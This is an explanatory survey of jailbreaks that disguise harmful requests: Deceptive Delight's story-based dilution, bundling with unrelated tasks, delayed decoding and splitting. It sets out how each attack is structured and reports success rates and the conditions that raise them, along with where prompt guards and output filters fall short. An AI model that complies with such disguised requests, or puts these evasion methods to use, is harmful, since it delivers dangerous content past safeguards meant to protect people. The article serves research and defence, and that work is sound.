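# Jailbreaks that hide or stage a harmful request: Deceptive Delight, controlled-release prompting and related attacks

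## What these jailbreaks are and the defences they have to pass

A jailbreak is an input that gets a language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT and similar chat services, to do what its safety measures should prevent. *Jailbreaking LLMs & VLMs* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) traces the word to the iPhone, where it first meant bypassing the restrictions Apple had built in. Jailbreaking a language model takes only the right words, with no software to install.

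The jailbreaks described here hide the harmful request. The attacker mixes it with harmless material, encodes it, or splits it into pieces that each look harmless. Many other jailbreaks state the request openly and try to make the model willing to answer it, for example by asking it to play a character who has no rules. Whether hiding the request works depends on what checks for it, and a modern chat service checks in several places.

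### The path of one message

In a typical service, a user's message first reaches a prompt guard, also called an input filter. This is a separate model, usually small and fast, that blocks messages that look harmful. It has to judge the prompt alone. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026), a technical report on a filter for model answers, notes that an input guard never observes the main model's answer. The guard also has very little time, because the user is waiting and the main model has not started its answer.

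If the guard lets the message through, it goes to the target model, the main language model that the attacker wants to answer the request. Developers give this model safety training so that it refuses harmful requests itself. The target model receives the whole conversation and is usually the most capable model in the chain. It can follow a long story, translate a rare language or work out a cipher, which helps it recognise a disguised request but also enables it to carry one out.

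Next comes the output filter, a separate model that checks the answer before or while the user sees it. Harm that was invisible in the prompt may be obvious here, since an answer is of little use to the attacker unless somebody can read it. Building such a filter is harder than it sounds, however. The team behind *HaloGuard 2.0* found that a filter with conventional training had learned a shortcut: it judged the prompt and largely ignored the response. Given matched pairs of safe and unsafe responses, it handled only 13.9% of the pairs correctly, and the team had to retrain it on 106,043 examples built around its own mistakes. An output filter with that habit shares the prompt guard's blind spot. (Exchange classifiers, which read the answer together with the prompt on purpose, are a separate design.)

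Some services add a monitor that reads the whole conversation, or several conversations. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI's safety report for the model, describes test conversations about self-harm and violence in which typically no single message reveals the user's intent. For such cases, OpenAI has a safeguard that combines safety signals from different conversations. Other monitoring happens after the model has answered, so it can lead to a closed account but cannot prevent the answer. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, lists this "offline monitoring" alongside its filters, access controls and safety training.

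A system doesn't always respond to a flag by refusing. When a filter on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 is triggered, the system sends the request to a less capable model. OpenAI's system checks voice conversations as they happen and can interrupt the spoken reply or end the call.

These defences work much better at some companies than at others. In July 2026 the research organisation FAR.AI tried 1,000 random combinations of known jailbreak techniques, including text encodings, on four leading models (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026, *AI Security Leaderboard*). It counted a combination as "universal" if it worked on more than 75% of the requests in at least one of five fields, such as chemical weapons or hacking. It found 63 universal jailbreaks for xAI's Grok 4.5, 18 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, and none for Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It mainly recommends independent checks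 on the input, the model's reasoning and the output, so that one check can fail without the whole system failing.

### Jailbreak and prompt injection

The attacker in a jailbreak is the user, whereas a prompt injection places instructions in something the model reads for the user, such as a web page, email or document, and the user may well be the victim. For example, a user might ask an assistant to summarise a web page that contains an instruction to forward the user's private messages. Forwarding messages is not harmful in itself, so training a model to refuse harmful requests is not enough to prevent this, and the model has to work out whose instructions to follow.

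OpenAI calls the web-page case "indirect" prompt injection, and uses "direct" prompt injection for a user's attempt to override the instructions of the company running the service. "Prompt injection" alone usually means the indirect kind. Prompt injection and jailbreaking share techniques. For example, an attacker can hide a payload, the harmful instruction inside a longer input, in either a web page or a chat message. Prompt injection is a shrinking problem, but it has not gone away. On 1,810 attacks collected by the testing company Gray Swan, the estimated chance of at least one success within 15 attempts was 8.5% for GPT-6 Astra, compared with 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

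### Three ways of hiding a request

Imagine that friends are planning a surprise party for Nora, and that Nora reads every message they send.

Dilution places a harmful request among harmless ones so that the whole looks harmless. The organiser could send a long shopping list with birthday candles between dishwasher tablets and cat food, and Nora would skim it and see groceries. Deceptive Delight is an example of dilution, since it puts an unsafe topic into a story with harmless ones. Dilution can work on both the prompt guard and the target model because both have to assess the message as a whole.

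Or the organiser could write the time and place as a puzzle that takes twenty minutes to solve. Nora has only ten seconds with the note, but the friend who receives it has all evening. This is delayed decoding, in which the request becomes readable only after the target model has worked it out. Controlled-release prompting is the main example. The method exploits a resource asymmetry, since the prompt guard is allowed much less computing time than the target model uses. It does not by itself overcome safety training, because the target model can still refuse the request after decoding it.

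Finally, the organiser could borrow a folding table from a neighbour on Monday, order a lemon cake on Wednesday and ask a cousin on Thursday to keep Saturday free. Nora reads every message, but none mentions a party. This is splitting, which researchers call a decomposition attack. The attacker divides a harmful task into steps that each look harmless. Even a perfect output filter may flag nothing, because each answer is harmless on its own. Only a defence that examines the steps together has a chance of catching the attack, and an attacker can weaken that too by spreading the steps over several accounts or several companies' models.

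Real attacks often combine these methods. Chen and colleagues describe one in which the attacker splits the payload into fragments, none of which triggers a filter, and has the model reassemble them within a single prompt. This is a kind of splitting, but it works much like delayed decoding.

### How researchers count success

A study of a jailbreak usually starts from a benchmark, a fixed set of harmful requests. AdvBench, from 2023, contains so many near-duplicates that researchers often use a selection of 50. HarmBench and JailbreakBench, both from 2024, add standard procedures. According to *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026), HarmBench uses classifiers trained for the task to mark an answer as a success or a failure, while JailbreakBench has a general language model decide whether the answer is safe. Whoever or whatever makes this decision is called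 the judge. The attack success rate is the share of attempts, or of harmful requests, for which the judge decides the attack worked.

The attack success rate can differ greatly depending on whether it counts requests or tries. Suppose researchers try 100 harmful requests 20 times each, and the model complies exactly once for 80 of them and never for the other 20. If one success in 20 tries is enough to count a request as broken, the attack success rate is 80%. As a share of all tries, it is 80 out of 2,000, or 4%. Both figures are correct, but the first is more relevant to an attacker who can keep retrying without consequence, and the second to one whose account gets closed after a few suspicious messages.

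If each try succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *K* tries is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*. With *p* at 1%, that comes to about 60% after 90 tries and 98% after 392. The figure of 392 comes from a 2023 study that Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) criticised in *Comparison requires valid measurement*. The study reported success rates of 89% for its own method and 31% for a rival, but it allowed its own method 392 answers per request and the rival only one. Chouldechova and colleagues then sent plain harmful requests, with no jailbreak, to the 2023 model Llama 2 7B. With 50 tries per request and the randomness of the answers set high, their success rate was 83%. The best of 17 jailbreaks in an earlier comparison had reached 88% on the same model, under a slightly different judge. Much of the success that papers attribute to clever jailbreaks may therefore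 come from repeated tries.

The choice of judge can change the measured success rate even more. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, ran eight attacks on three small open models. One attack translated the request into a language that is rare in training data, such as Zulu or Hmong. It scored 96.0% when the judge only checked that the answer contained no stock refusal phrases, and 2.7% when a language model also scored how specific and convincing the answer was. For one of the three models, the researchers read the selected answers and found that 31 of 50 merely translated the request back into English. Checking only for refusals is especially likely to overstate the success of attacks that hide a request, because a model that can't work out the hidden request tends to give a confused answer that contains no refusal.

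Even a decent judge distorts low success rates. The expected reported rate is the true success rate times the share of successes the judge recognises, plus the true failure rate times the share of failures it wrongly counts as successes. If an attack works 2% of the time, and the judge recognises 90% of successes but also passes 10% of failures, the expected reported rate is 11.6%. Maple and colleagues found that their own model judges tended to mark safe answers as unsafe. Their results also show why a comparison without any attack is useful. Across eight open models, 11.08% of answers to the plain requests were counted as unsafe, and the attacks raised this to 18.65%.

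A headline success rate also depends on how many versions of the attack the researchers tried and which layers of defence were switched on. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 36 versions of bijection learning, which teaches the model an invented code inside the prompt. The best version reached 81% on one small model, about five times the rate of the typical version. Most published rates cover the target model alone. OpenAI says in its system card that its jailbreak tests measure only "one layer" and leave out the filters that run in production. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports refusal rates of 91.5% for the new model and 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol on its tests of hacking requests. Yet FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol in the form available to users, which suggests that the other layers can contribute a lot.

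### What the defender pays

A useful defence must miss few attacks while keeping down false positives (harmless requests that a filter wrongly flags), cost and delay. *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters* (Xin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) measured all four. The study merged AdvBench, HarmBench, JailbreakBench and two other sets into 417 harmful requests and paired each with a harmless request on the same topic. It also tested the filters on jailbreaks, including CodeChameleon, a delayed-decoding attack that encrypts the request and puts the decryption routine in a programming task. The target models date from 2023 and 2024, and the encrypted prompts in the table went to GPT-4o.

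| Filter | Plain harmful requests caught | Harmless twins wrongly flagged | Encrypted prompts caught at the input | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI moderation API | 77% | 5% | 10% | 0.46 s |
| LlamaGuard | 96% | 6% | 39% | 0.03 s |
| PromptGuard | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0.22 s |
| InjecGuard | 46% | 6% | 100% | 0.03 s |
| GradSafe | 98% | 12% | 0% | 40.67 s |
| o3 (a reasoning model) | 99% | 14% | 97% | 7.22 s |

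(The delays follow the units in the study's own table. Its text gives milliseconds, which is hard to believe for a reasoning model.)

Xin and colleagues conclude that at least one filter can detect nearly every attack they tried, and that earlier studies had therefore overstated the danger. Their criticism of earlier studies is fair, but their detection claim depends partly on PromptGuard, which no service could use because it also flagged every harmless request. Without it, only InjecGuard and o3 reliably caught the encrypted prompts at the input. InjecGuard missed more than half of the plain harmful requests, so it may have been reacting more to the odd format than to the content. Using o3 took about seven seconds and cost roughly one cent per exchange. LlamaGuard was fast and accurate on plain requests but let 61% of the encrypted ones through. It did much better when checking the model's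 output, flagging 85% of the answers.

A false positive rate that looks small in such tables can affect many people in practice. If a service handles a million messages a day and 100 of them are harmful, a filter that wrongly flags just 1% of harmless messages will block about 10,000 of them to stop at most 100 harmful ones. Anthropic accepted this kind of trade-off when it launched Claude Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked. It calls the probably harmless requests that it blocks anyway a "safety margin". Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced an update in August that cut the number of biology requests diverted to a weaker model by about 85%, although professional work in virology or toxicology was still diverted. Anthropic again chose a wide margin for the later Fable 5.1 because the model had become better at hacking.

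Screening content in two stages is a common way to reduce cost and delay. For topics such as biology and self-harm, OpenAI first runs small, fast classifiers to pick out content on the topic, and a slower reasoning model then reviews that content. This works well for requests that are visibly about biology, but if a request is hidden and the small classifier does not recognise its topic, the slower model never reviews it.

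## Deceptive Delight: an unsafe topic placed in a story with harmless ones

Deceptive Delight is a simple form of dilution. The attacker asks for a story that connects an unsafe topic with two pleasant ones, such as a wedding and a graduation, and then asks for more detail. This takes no code, no cipher and no knowledge of how the model works. Unit 42, the threat research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, introduced the attack in its October 2024 article *Deceptive Delight*.

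### How the conversation goes

The attacker first names the three topics and asks the target model for a story that links them logically. In the second turn, the attacker asks the model to expand on each topic. The unsafe content often appears in this reply, among further details about the wedding. The attacker can use an optional third turn to ask for more on the unsafe topic alone.

The first message states the unsafe topic plainly, disguised only by the harmless material around it. The second message contains no harmful words, so a prompt guard that checks only the newest message would find nothing to flag. It would need the earlier conversation to identify what "each topic" refers to.

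Other attacks also spread a request over several turns. Crescendo, for example, starts with an innocent question and escalates step by step. Deceptive Delight is shorter and follows a fixed plan, which makes it easy to test on a large scale.

### The test on eight models

Unit 42 wrote 40 unsafe topics in six categories: hate, harassment, self-harm, sexual content, violence and "dangerous". It made five versions of the attack for each topic, varying the harmless topics or their number, and ran each version five times. That gives 1,000 attempts per model, or 8,000 across all eight models. Unit 42 kept the models anonymous, but the article's date means they are from 2024 or earlier.

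A language model scored each answer from 0 to 5 for harmfulness and from 0 to 5 for quality, meaning how relevant and detailed it was on the unsafe topic. An attempt counted as a success if it scored at least 3 on both. The quality score helps exclude vague or confused answers.

When Unit 42 sent the unsafe topics directly, 5.8% of attempts succeeded, compared with an average of 64.6% using Deceptive Delight. Models that answered more of the direct requests also tended to be more vulnerable to the attack.

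The 64.6% is a share of all attempts, so repeated tries do not inflate it. But the 8,000 attempts cover only 200 distinct versions of the attack, all built on 40 topics that one team wrote.

The figure also depends on the judge. Unit 42 found that the success rate dropped markedly when it required the top score of 5 on both scales. It defends its use of a model as judge by citing other studies, including one in which a judge agreed with the correct labels 90.7% of the time, but it reports no human check of its own scores. *MT-JailBench* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested five other multi-turn attacks and counted a success only if three different judges agreed. On GPT-4o, a 2024 model, success rates fell by 43 and 69 percentage points for the two attacks that had used a yes-or-no judge, and by 9 to 21 points for the three that had used a five-point scale. Unit 42's judge resembles the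 five-point kind, so a stricter count would probably lower its figure but still leave it above 5.8%.

The results by category are harder to interpret. Unit 42 writes that violence tended to have the highest success rate and that sexual content and hate had much lower rates, but the description attached to its chart puts self-harm and "dangerous" at the top. Unit 42 suggests that most models have stronger guardrails against sexual content and hate speech, but warns that its choice of topics and its judge may have biased the comparison. The 40 topics were split across six categories, an average of fewer than seven each.

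Maple and colleagues found almost the opposite order for plain requests. The eight open models they tested gave unsafe answers to 1.56% of requests about violent crimes, 17.71% of those about hate and 20.31% of those about sexual content. Under attack, the differences between categories shrank, and the rate for sexual content fell to 17.67%. The two studies used different models and judges, so their results don't contradict each other. A model that reliably refuses plain requests about violence may still write about violence in a story, where it is common.

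### What the extra turns add

From the second turn to the third, the average harmfulness score rose by 21% and the average quality score by 33%. The success rate was usually highest at the third turn. A fourth turn brought no gain, and on some models the scores fell slightly.

Unit 42 attributes the decline to the amount of unsafe text already in the conversation by then, and says that adding more makes the model's safety training more likely to take effect. This is plausible, but Unit 42 did not test it. The model may also have little left to add after two rounds of elaboration, which would explain why the scores level off but not why they fall.

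It is also unclear how much the third turn helps break the model's resistance, since the model has often produced unsafe content by then. Asking for more detail at that point yields more detail, as it would on any subject. *PsychJail* (2026) found a similar pattern in an attack that uses persuasion over up to five turns. On all four target models, the median successful attack succeeded on the first turn, and the later turns mostly continued conversations in which the attack had already worked.

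Yet the number of turns can matter a lot. In *Emerging Vulnerabilities in Frontier Models*, Gibbs, Kosak-Hine and colleagues (2024) built a set of jailbreaks, each written both as a single message and as a conversation with equivalent content. The two formats had different success rates, and a defence against one did not guarantee protection against the other. In Cisco's *Proprietary Problems*, a study of 15 commercial models, Google's Gemini 3 Pro and a version of xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast were more vulnerable to multi-turn attacks than to single messages, with gaps of more than 54 percentage points, while all three of Amazon's Nova models were less vulnerable to multi-turn attacks.

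Unit 42 compared a direct request with an attack of two or more turns, so some of the increase in success rate from 5.8% to 64.6% may come from using several turns rather than from mixing harmless topics with the unsafe one.

### Is the model really distracted?

According to Unit 42, the attack works because language models have a limited "attention span", so a model given a mix of safe and unsafe material focuses on the safe part and overlooks the rest.

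Unit 42 did not test this explanation, and its figures give little support for it. The prompts are a few sentences long, while the models of 2024 could handle far longer texts. If harmless topics distract the model, more of them should distract it more, but Unit 42 measured success rates of 63.7% with one harmless topic, 68.6% with two and 60.5% with three. It calls the differences insignificant and attributes the drop at three to lower quality, which makes sense if the unsafe topic gets a smaller share of the answer. If dilution worked by simple averaging, with each harmless topic making the whole prompt look safer, there should also be a clearer rise, at least in how often the model complies.

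Unit 42 gives no success rate for a story with zero harmless topics. If a story about the unsafe topic alone succeeded 60% of the time, the harmless topics would add little, whereas a rate of 10% would mean that the first harmless topic accounts for most of the attack's success. Unit 42 also didn't try the three topics as a plain list without a story, or the whole request in a single message. Without these comparisons, its test cannot separate the effects of the harmless topics, the story and the extra turns.

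The closest thing to the missing comparison comes from a related attack. In *Dagger Behind Smile*, Song, Xie and colleagues (2025) placed harmful requests in a story with a happy ending, then repeated the test without that ending. They used the 520 requests in AdvBench and counted an attack as successful when GPT-4 rated the answer at least 4 out of 5 for harmfulness.

| Target model | Story without the happy ending | Story with the happy ending |
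|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58.3% | 90.4% |
| Llama 3 70B | 51.0% | 68.3% |
| Gemini Pro | 70.4% | 82.4% |
| GPT-4o mini | 94.6% | 96.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 94.0% | 95.4% |
| Gemini Flash | 93.3% | 100% |

The story alone succeeded on more than half of the requests for every model, and on more than nine in ten for the three small ones. The cheerful element helped mainly on the larger models. If Deceptive Delight works the same way, its success comes mainly from the story, and the weddings and graduations help by making the story pleasant. The comparison is imperfect because the happy ending changes the plot as well as the mood, which can lead the model to treat the harmful passage as part of a good outcome.

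Galisai, Cifani and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Humanities Benchmark*, rewrote harmful requests as tasks in literary or scholarly interpretation and sent each one as a single message to 31 models. The original requests succeeded 3.84% of the time, while the rewritten ones averaged 55.14%, with the five styles ranging from 36.83% to 64.68%. The increase was nearly the same size as Unit 42's, without extra turns or unrelated pleasant topics. The judges were told to mark doubtful answers as unsafe, which probably raised the figures somewhat. The rewriting also changed more than the genre, because it buried the requests in unusual language.

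Some research supports an explanation based on attention. Song and colleagues measured how strongly each word of a prompt pushed Llama 3 8B towards refusing or towards writing the scene. In a direct request, a few harmful words had most of the influence. In the story version, the influence was spread more evenly, and its variance fell from 0.259 to 0.070. But the story prompts are also much longer, and each word would probably have less influence in a long prompt anyway. The happy ending also made almost no difference on that model.

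*Chain-of-Thought Hijacking* (2025) gives a more detailed account for models that reason at length before answering. The attack makes the model work through a long harmless puzzle first. As the reasoning grew longer, the internal signal associated with refusal weakened for harmful requests but stayed comparatively stable for harmless ones. The explanation is that the harmful words make up only a small fraction of the text the model draws on. This is evidence that harmless text can weaken a refusal, but the attack needs a great deal of such text, whereas Deceptive Delight adds only two harmless topics.

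Irrelevant text can also lower a model's scores when nobody is attacking it. Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Noise*, put unrelated documents or old chats in front of test questions. On a test of whether models express a survival instinct, an unrelated chat lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 84.4 to 53.7. On a test of social bias, an unrelated document lowered its score only from 94.0 to 90.0, but a misleading passage written to resemble the question lowered it to 60.5. The effect varies with the material and the task, and none of these results measures whether a model refuses harmful requests.

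Alternatively, the model may notice the unsafe topic and write about it anyway. *HARC* (2026) measured separate internal signals for recognising harm and for refusing. With DAN, a well-known jailbreak that assigns the model a role, the harm signal stayed intact while the model read the prompt, and only the refusal signal weakened. With CodeAttack, both signals weakened. Nobody seems to have made these measurements for Deceptive Delight, so we don't know which of the two attacks it resembles.

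The choice of defence depends partly on why the attack works. If the model fails to detect the unsafe topic, a separate check could help, such as a filter that examines each topic on its own. If the model detects the topic but complies because the request is fictional, detecting it again won't help much. Developers would have to train the model to treat working instructions as dangerous even when a character in a story recites them.

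### What the filters would have caught

Unit 42 switched off all content filters to test the models' built-in safety mechanisms. The 64.6% success rate therefore measures only how often the attack gets past safety training.

The article recommends content filters as a defence but also predicts that harmless material will mislead them, and it measures neither effect. Song and colleagues ran their happy-ending prompts through Llama Guard 3, a filter made by Meta, and 48.85% got past it, compared with 15.77% and 9.23% for two older attacks that also disguise the request. A filter of this kind would have stopped about half of the happy-ending attempts at the input, which is helpful but far from sufficient.

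An output filter could catch a successful answer, because the harmful material is all in one place. But the filter has to find a few dangerous sentences among paragraphs about a wedding and classify them as instructions even though they appear in a story. Checking the answer passage by passage might make this easier but produce more false positives on ordinary crime fiction.

### DeepSeek and later models

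In January 2025 Unit 42 tested the attack on a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. *Recent Jailbreaks Demonstrate Emerging Threat to DeepSeek* reports that the attack worked on both hacking tasks Unit 42 tried. The model wrote commands for attacking a database and a script for running commands remotely on Windows computers, although Unit 42 describes the script as "semi-rudimentary".

The article reports "significant bypass rates" but doesn't give the rates or the number of attempts. It shows the model refusing a direct request for a phishing email, but doesn't show it refusing a direct request for either of the two hacking tasks. The model was one of DeepSeek's distilled versions, smaller models trained to imitate a larger one. Unit 42 did not test the versions on DeepSeek's own website, but had "no reason to believe" that they would respond differently.

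The harmless topics in the published example were a university computer science programme and a hacking competition. They give a respectable reason for writing a hacking script but hardly distract from it. Unit 42 proposed that the attack works by distraction, but giving a respectable reason may be more effective on a model that pays close attention.

*Camouflage & Distraction* (2025), by the network testing company Keysight, reports that the attack also worked on xAI's Grok in a single request, which included an invented earlier reply from the model. Because that reply stood in for a real turn, the result doesn't show that the conversation is unnecessary. Keysight gives no success rate and doesn't say which version of Grok it used. It had also just added the attack to a security testing product that it sells.

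No one appears to have published a measured replication of Deceptive Delight on the models of 2025 and 2026, so its current success rate is unknown. Results for similar attacks suggest that the rate has fallen a lot on some models and perhaps not at all on others. Zhang and colleagues gave their five multi-turn attacks equal budgets and again required three judges to agree. The attacks succeeded on 18% to 67% of requests with GPT-4o and on 8% to 25% with GPT-5.

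In the tests by Galisai and colleagues, the rewritten requests succeeded 9.2% of the time on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 30.2% on GPT-5.4, compared with 73.2% on Gemini 3.1 Pro and 77.2% on Grok 4.20. Cisco's multi-turn attacks produced a similar spread, with success rates of 16.2% for Claude Opus 4.6, 24.7% for GPT-5.4, 73.4% for Gemini 3 Pro and 88.3% for Grok 4.1 Fast without reasoning (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Cisco reports that turning on reasoning lowered the rate for Grok 4.1 Fast by almost 45 percentage points.

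## Bundling a harmful request with unrelated tasks

Deceptive Delight uses a story to connect an unsafe topic to harmless ones. An attacker can also skip the story and put the harmful request in one message with ordinary tasks that need not relate to it, such as translating a sentence or sorting reviews into positive and negative. Two researchers described this form of dilution mathematically in October 2026, but the idea is about three years older.

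### From one wrapper to a list of tasks

*Prompt Packer* (Jiang, Chen and Tang, 2023) puts the harmful request inside a single task that looks harmless. One version asks the model to reply in character, and the other to continue a novel. With GPT-4, the novel-continuation version succeeded on 97% of 100 harmful requests, compared with 7% for the plain requests. The character version succeeded on 83.5% of requests from AdvBench.

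Retries helped the attack a lot. It ran up to ten times per request in the character version and up to five times in the novel version, stopping as soon as the judge, ChatGPT, called an answer harmful. In a sample of 200 verdicts, humans agreed with ChatGPT 90% of the time for the character version and 82% for the novel version. But each retry gives the judge another chance to call a failed answer harmful by mistake. If a judge wrongly called one in ten failed answers harmful, an attack that never worked would still score 41% after five tries.

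*Distract Large Language Models for Automatic Jailbreak Attack* (Xiao, Yang and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack that gives the model a complicated main task, adds an unrelated harmful request as a side task, and tells the model to drop the main task when it answers. Without that last instruction, the answer tends to get mixed up with the main task. A second language model wrote the wording and improved it over 2,500 test queries. With one try per request, the best wording succeeded on 66.7% of 50 requests with GPT-3.5 and 38.0% with GPT-4. None of the plain requests worked on either model.

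Xiao and colleagues also removed parts of the attack to see which ones mattered. When they stopped hiding the harmful request, the success rate fell from 34% to 2% on Llama 2 but stayed at 34% on GPT-3.5. When they removed the instruction to drop the main task, the rate fell to 8% on GPT-3.5 but hardly changed on Llama 2. A simple defence, wrapping the user's message in a reminder to answer responsibly, worked fairly well, cutting the rate on GPT-4 from 38% to 6%. A filter that looks for unnatural text stopped none of the prompts, because they read like ordinary writing.

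In *SequentialBreak*, Saiem, Shanto and colleagues (2024) replaced the single main task with a series, placing one harmful item among several harmless ones in a single message. The message may be a list of questions, a dialogue to complete or a game with several levels. They tested six templates on the 100 requests in JailbreakBench. Success rates on GPT-4o ranged from 84% to 99%, depending on the template and which of two judges scored the responses. On Llama 3 8B, one template succeeded only 32% to 35% of the time.

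Adding more harmless items made the attack work better. In one of the game templates, success on Llama 3 rose from 57% with three levels to 78% with seven. But the position of the harmful item mattered far more. The attack succeeded 2% of the time when the harmful item came first and 80% when it came fourth. *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input* (Ghorbanpour and Fraser, 2025) reports a consistent result on a different task. When the same Llama 3 model and two others had to pick out toxic or hateful sentences from long lists, they generally did best with sentences near the beginning.

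### Dilution as an average

Tian and Tandon (2026), in *Intent-Hiding Jailbreaks*, treat dilution as a problem of choosing tasks. Each task *i* has an estimated probability *e*ᵢ that a judge would call it harmful. A bundle of *k* tasks, one of which is the harmful request, gets the average as its score:

*r* = (1/*k*) × (*e*₁ + *e*₂ + … + *e*ₖ)

The average comes from assuming that an observer sees which tasks are in the bundle but can't tell which one the attacker wants, and so treats them all as equally likely. The chance that the wanted task is harmful is then the average of each task's chance of being harmful.

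Tian and Tandon made the estimates by comparing the probabilities that Llama Guard 3 gave to the labels "safe" and "unsafe". A request for ways around plagiarism-detection software scored 0.9975. If the user also asks whether the object of a sentence is singular or plural, a task that scored 0.00014, the bundle scores the average, (0.9975 + 0.00014) / 2, or about 0.499. With three harmless tasks, including translating a Persian sentence into Polish, the score is about 0.25. Since the harmless tasks add almost nothing, the score is roughly 0.9975 divided by the total number of tasks.

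| Tasks in the message, including the harmful one | Approximate bundle score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.998 |
| 2 | 0.499 |
| 4 | 0.250 |
| 6 | 0.166 |
| 9 | 0.111 |
| 10 | 0.100 |

In this theory, the ideal bundle has the same score as the average task the observer might see, so the observer learns nothing new about the user's intent from it. Tian and Tandon put this reference level at 0.103 by assuming that 10% of all tasks are harmful. The plagiarism request scores just above that level with nine tasks and just below it with ten. For the 99 harmful requests that started above the reference level, the median number of tasks needed to reach it was 9.7, in a version of the calculation that allows fractions of a task.

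The figure of about ten tasks depends heavily on the assumption that 10% of tasks are harmful, which Tian and Tandon chose as an illustration, not as an estimate of real traffic. If only 1% of tasks were harmful, the same calculation would give a reference level of 0.016, and the attacker would need more than 60 tasks.

A filter blocks whatever scores above some threshold, so an attacker only has to get the bundle's average score below it. This is easy. Adding the harmless tasks in order, lowest score first, until the average is low enough always gives the smallest bundle that works. The attacker doesn't need to hit the reference level exactly. With whole tasks and a limit on their number, that problem is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every case quickly.

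The formula doesn't account for the wording or the order of the tasks, although order made the difference between 2% and 80% in the game template. Tian and Tandon acknowledge that a plain list of tasks may leave the harmful purpose obvious, while a smooth rewrite may hide it or lose the request altogether.

### The experiment on small open models

Tian and Tandon combined 100 harmful goals from JailbreakBench with 50 harmless language exercises. For each goal, they drew 20 bundles of each size from two to six tasks, favouring exercises with low scores. Alibaba's open model Qwen3-32B turned each bundle into one connected request. Open models from 2024 and 2025 then answered the requests. The largest had 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), which is small by current standards. A HarmBench classifier checked whether each answer achieved the original goal, and one success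 was enough for the goal to count as reached.

| Model | Goals reached by the direct request | Goals reached with up to five added tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 3% | 96% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 | 0% | 73% |
| Mistral 7B | 60% | 99% |
| Gemma 3 4B, base version | 19% | 96% |

With Qwen3-4B, a single added task raised the rate from 3% to 86%. Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 is the same size but had different post-training, the stage after initial training on text in which developers usually teach a model to refuse. Its rate reached 35% with one added task and 73% with up to five. Size made almost no difference among the original Qwen3 models: those with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters all ended between 96% and 99%. At least among small models, training seems to matter more than size.

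The wording of the requests mattered too. When the smaller Qwen3-14B wrote them from the same bundles, the rate for Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 dropped from 73% to 57%. The bundles' average scores were unchanged, so the averaging model can't account for the difference.

The experiment also stopped well short of the theory's ideal. With six tasks, a request that starts at 0.9975 still scores about 0.17, and most of the gain on Qwen3-4B came at a score of about 0.5. If hiding is what got these requests past safety training, they needed much less of it than the theory's ideal.

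### One try against a hundred

Tian and Tandon tried the direct request once but made 20 more attempts at each bundle size, up to 100 in all. If every bundled request had an independent 9.4% chance of working, 20 attempts would succeed at least once for 86% of the goals. Repetition can greatly raise the success rate even without any disguise, as Chouldechova and colleagues showed with plain requests to Llama 2. A fairer test would have given each harmful goal 20 different wordings with no added tasks. Repeating the direct request word for word would not have helped, because Tian and Tandon had set the randomness of the answers to zero.

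The Gemma result also casts doubt on whether hiding the harmful request explains the increase. The base version has had only the initial training on text, so it has learned little refusal behavior that the harmless tasks could bypass. Yet the attack's success rate rose from 19% to 96%, and the model gave blank answers to 4,718 of its 10,100 requests. On this model, the extra tries and new wording probably contributed more to the increase than hiding did.

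Besides adding tasks, Qwen3-32B gave the user an academic purpose, such as writing a research paper, in three of the four rewritten requests that Tian and Tandon print. A respectable reason may help an attack by itself, as it may have done in Unit 42's test on DeepSeek. Some rewrites also soften the request. One goal was to get instructions for spreading disinformation during a disaster, but the version with one added task asks for an analysis of the strategies people use.

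Some of the successes also look mild. The published excerpt from a successful answer to the plagiarism request contains advice that many writing guides would also include, which is to change sentence structure and not just swap synonyms.

Tian and Tandon had a second, small judge model rate how fully each answer carried out the harmful goal, on a scale from 0 to 1. For Qwen3-4B, the average score was 0.105 for direct requests, 0.092 with one added task and 0.076 with five. On all six models they report, answers to bundled requests scored lower on average than answers to direct ones. The contrast is sharpest for Mistral 7B, where the average score fell from 0.233 to 0.061 while the share of goals reached rose from 60% to 99%.

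Tian and Tandon point out that these averages include refusals and failures and so don't prove that the successful answers were poor. A jailbreak tax, a loss of answer quality caused by the attack, is possible but unproven here. The averages do limit how many answers can have been good, since an average of 0.076 means that at most 7.6% received full marks.

The ratings also look noisy. The HarmBench classifier counted only three of the 100 direct requests to Qwen3-4B as successes. Even with full marks, those three would contribute only 0.03 to the average of 0.105, so the rest must come from answers that the classifier counted as failures.

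The experiment shows that someone who can send a small open model a hundred variations of a harmful request will usually get at least one answer that a classifier counts as harmful, but it doesn't show how much the harmless tasks contribute. None of the four bundling studies tested a leading model of 2026. Those models differed widely on the single-message disguises that Galisai and colleagues tried, so a single figure for bundling would probably mean little.

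### Would a filter catch the bundle?

Tian and Tandon submitted every request without filtering, so their experiment doesn't show that any bundle gets past a filter. They used Llama Guard to score the tasks one at a time, then averaged the scores. A real filter reads the finished message as a whole, and its score may be far from that average. They describe a search that would score each finished request and discard those that look too harmful, but they didn't use it in the experiment.

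Saiem and colleagues offer better evidence that bundling can mislead a real filter. They checked three templates, and OpenAI's moderation API flagged at most two prompts from each. In the tests by Xin and colleagues, the same service caught 77% of plain harmful requests. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different requests at different times, but the gap is very large. An output filter would again have to find the harmful answer among harmless ones, whereas Saiem and colleagues extracted it before sending it to the judges.

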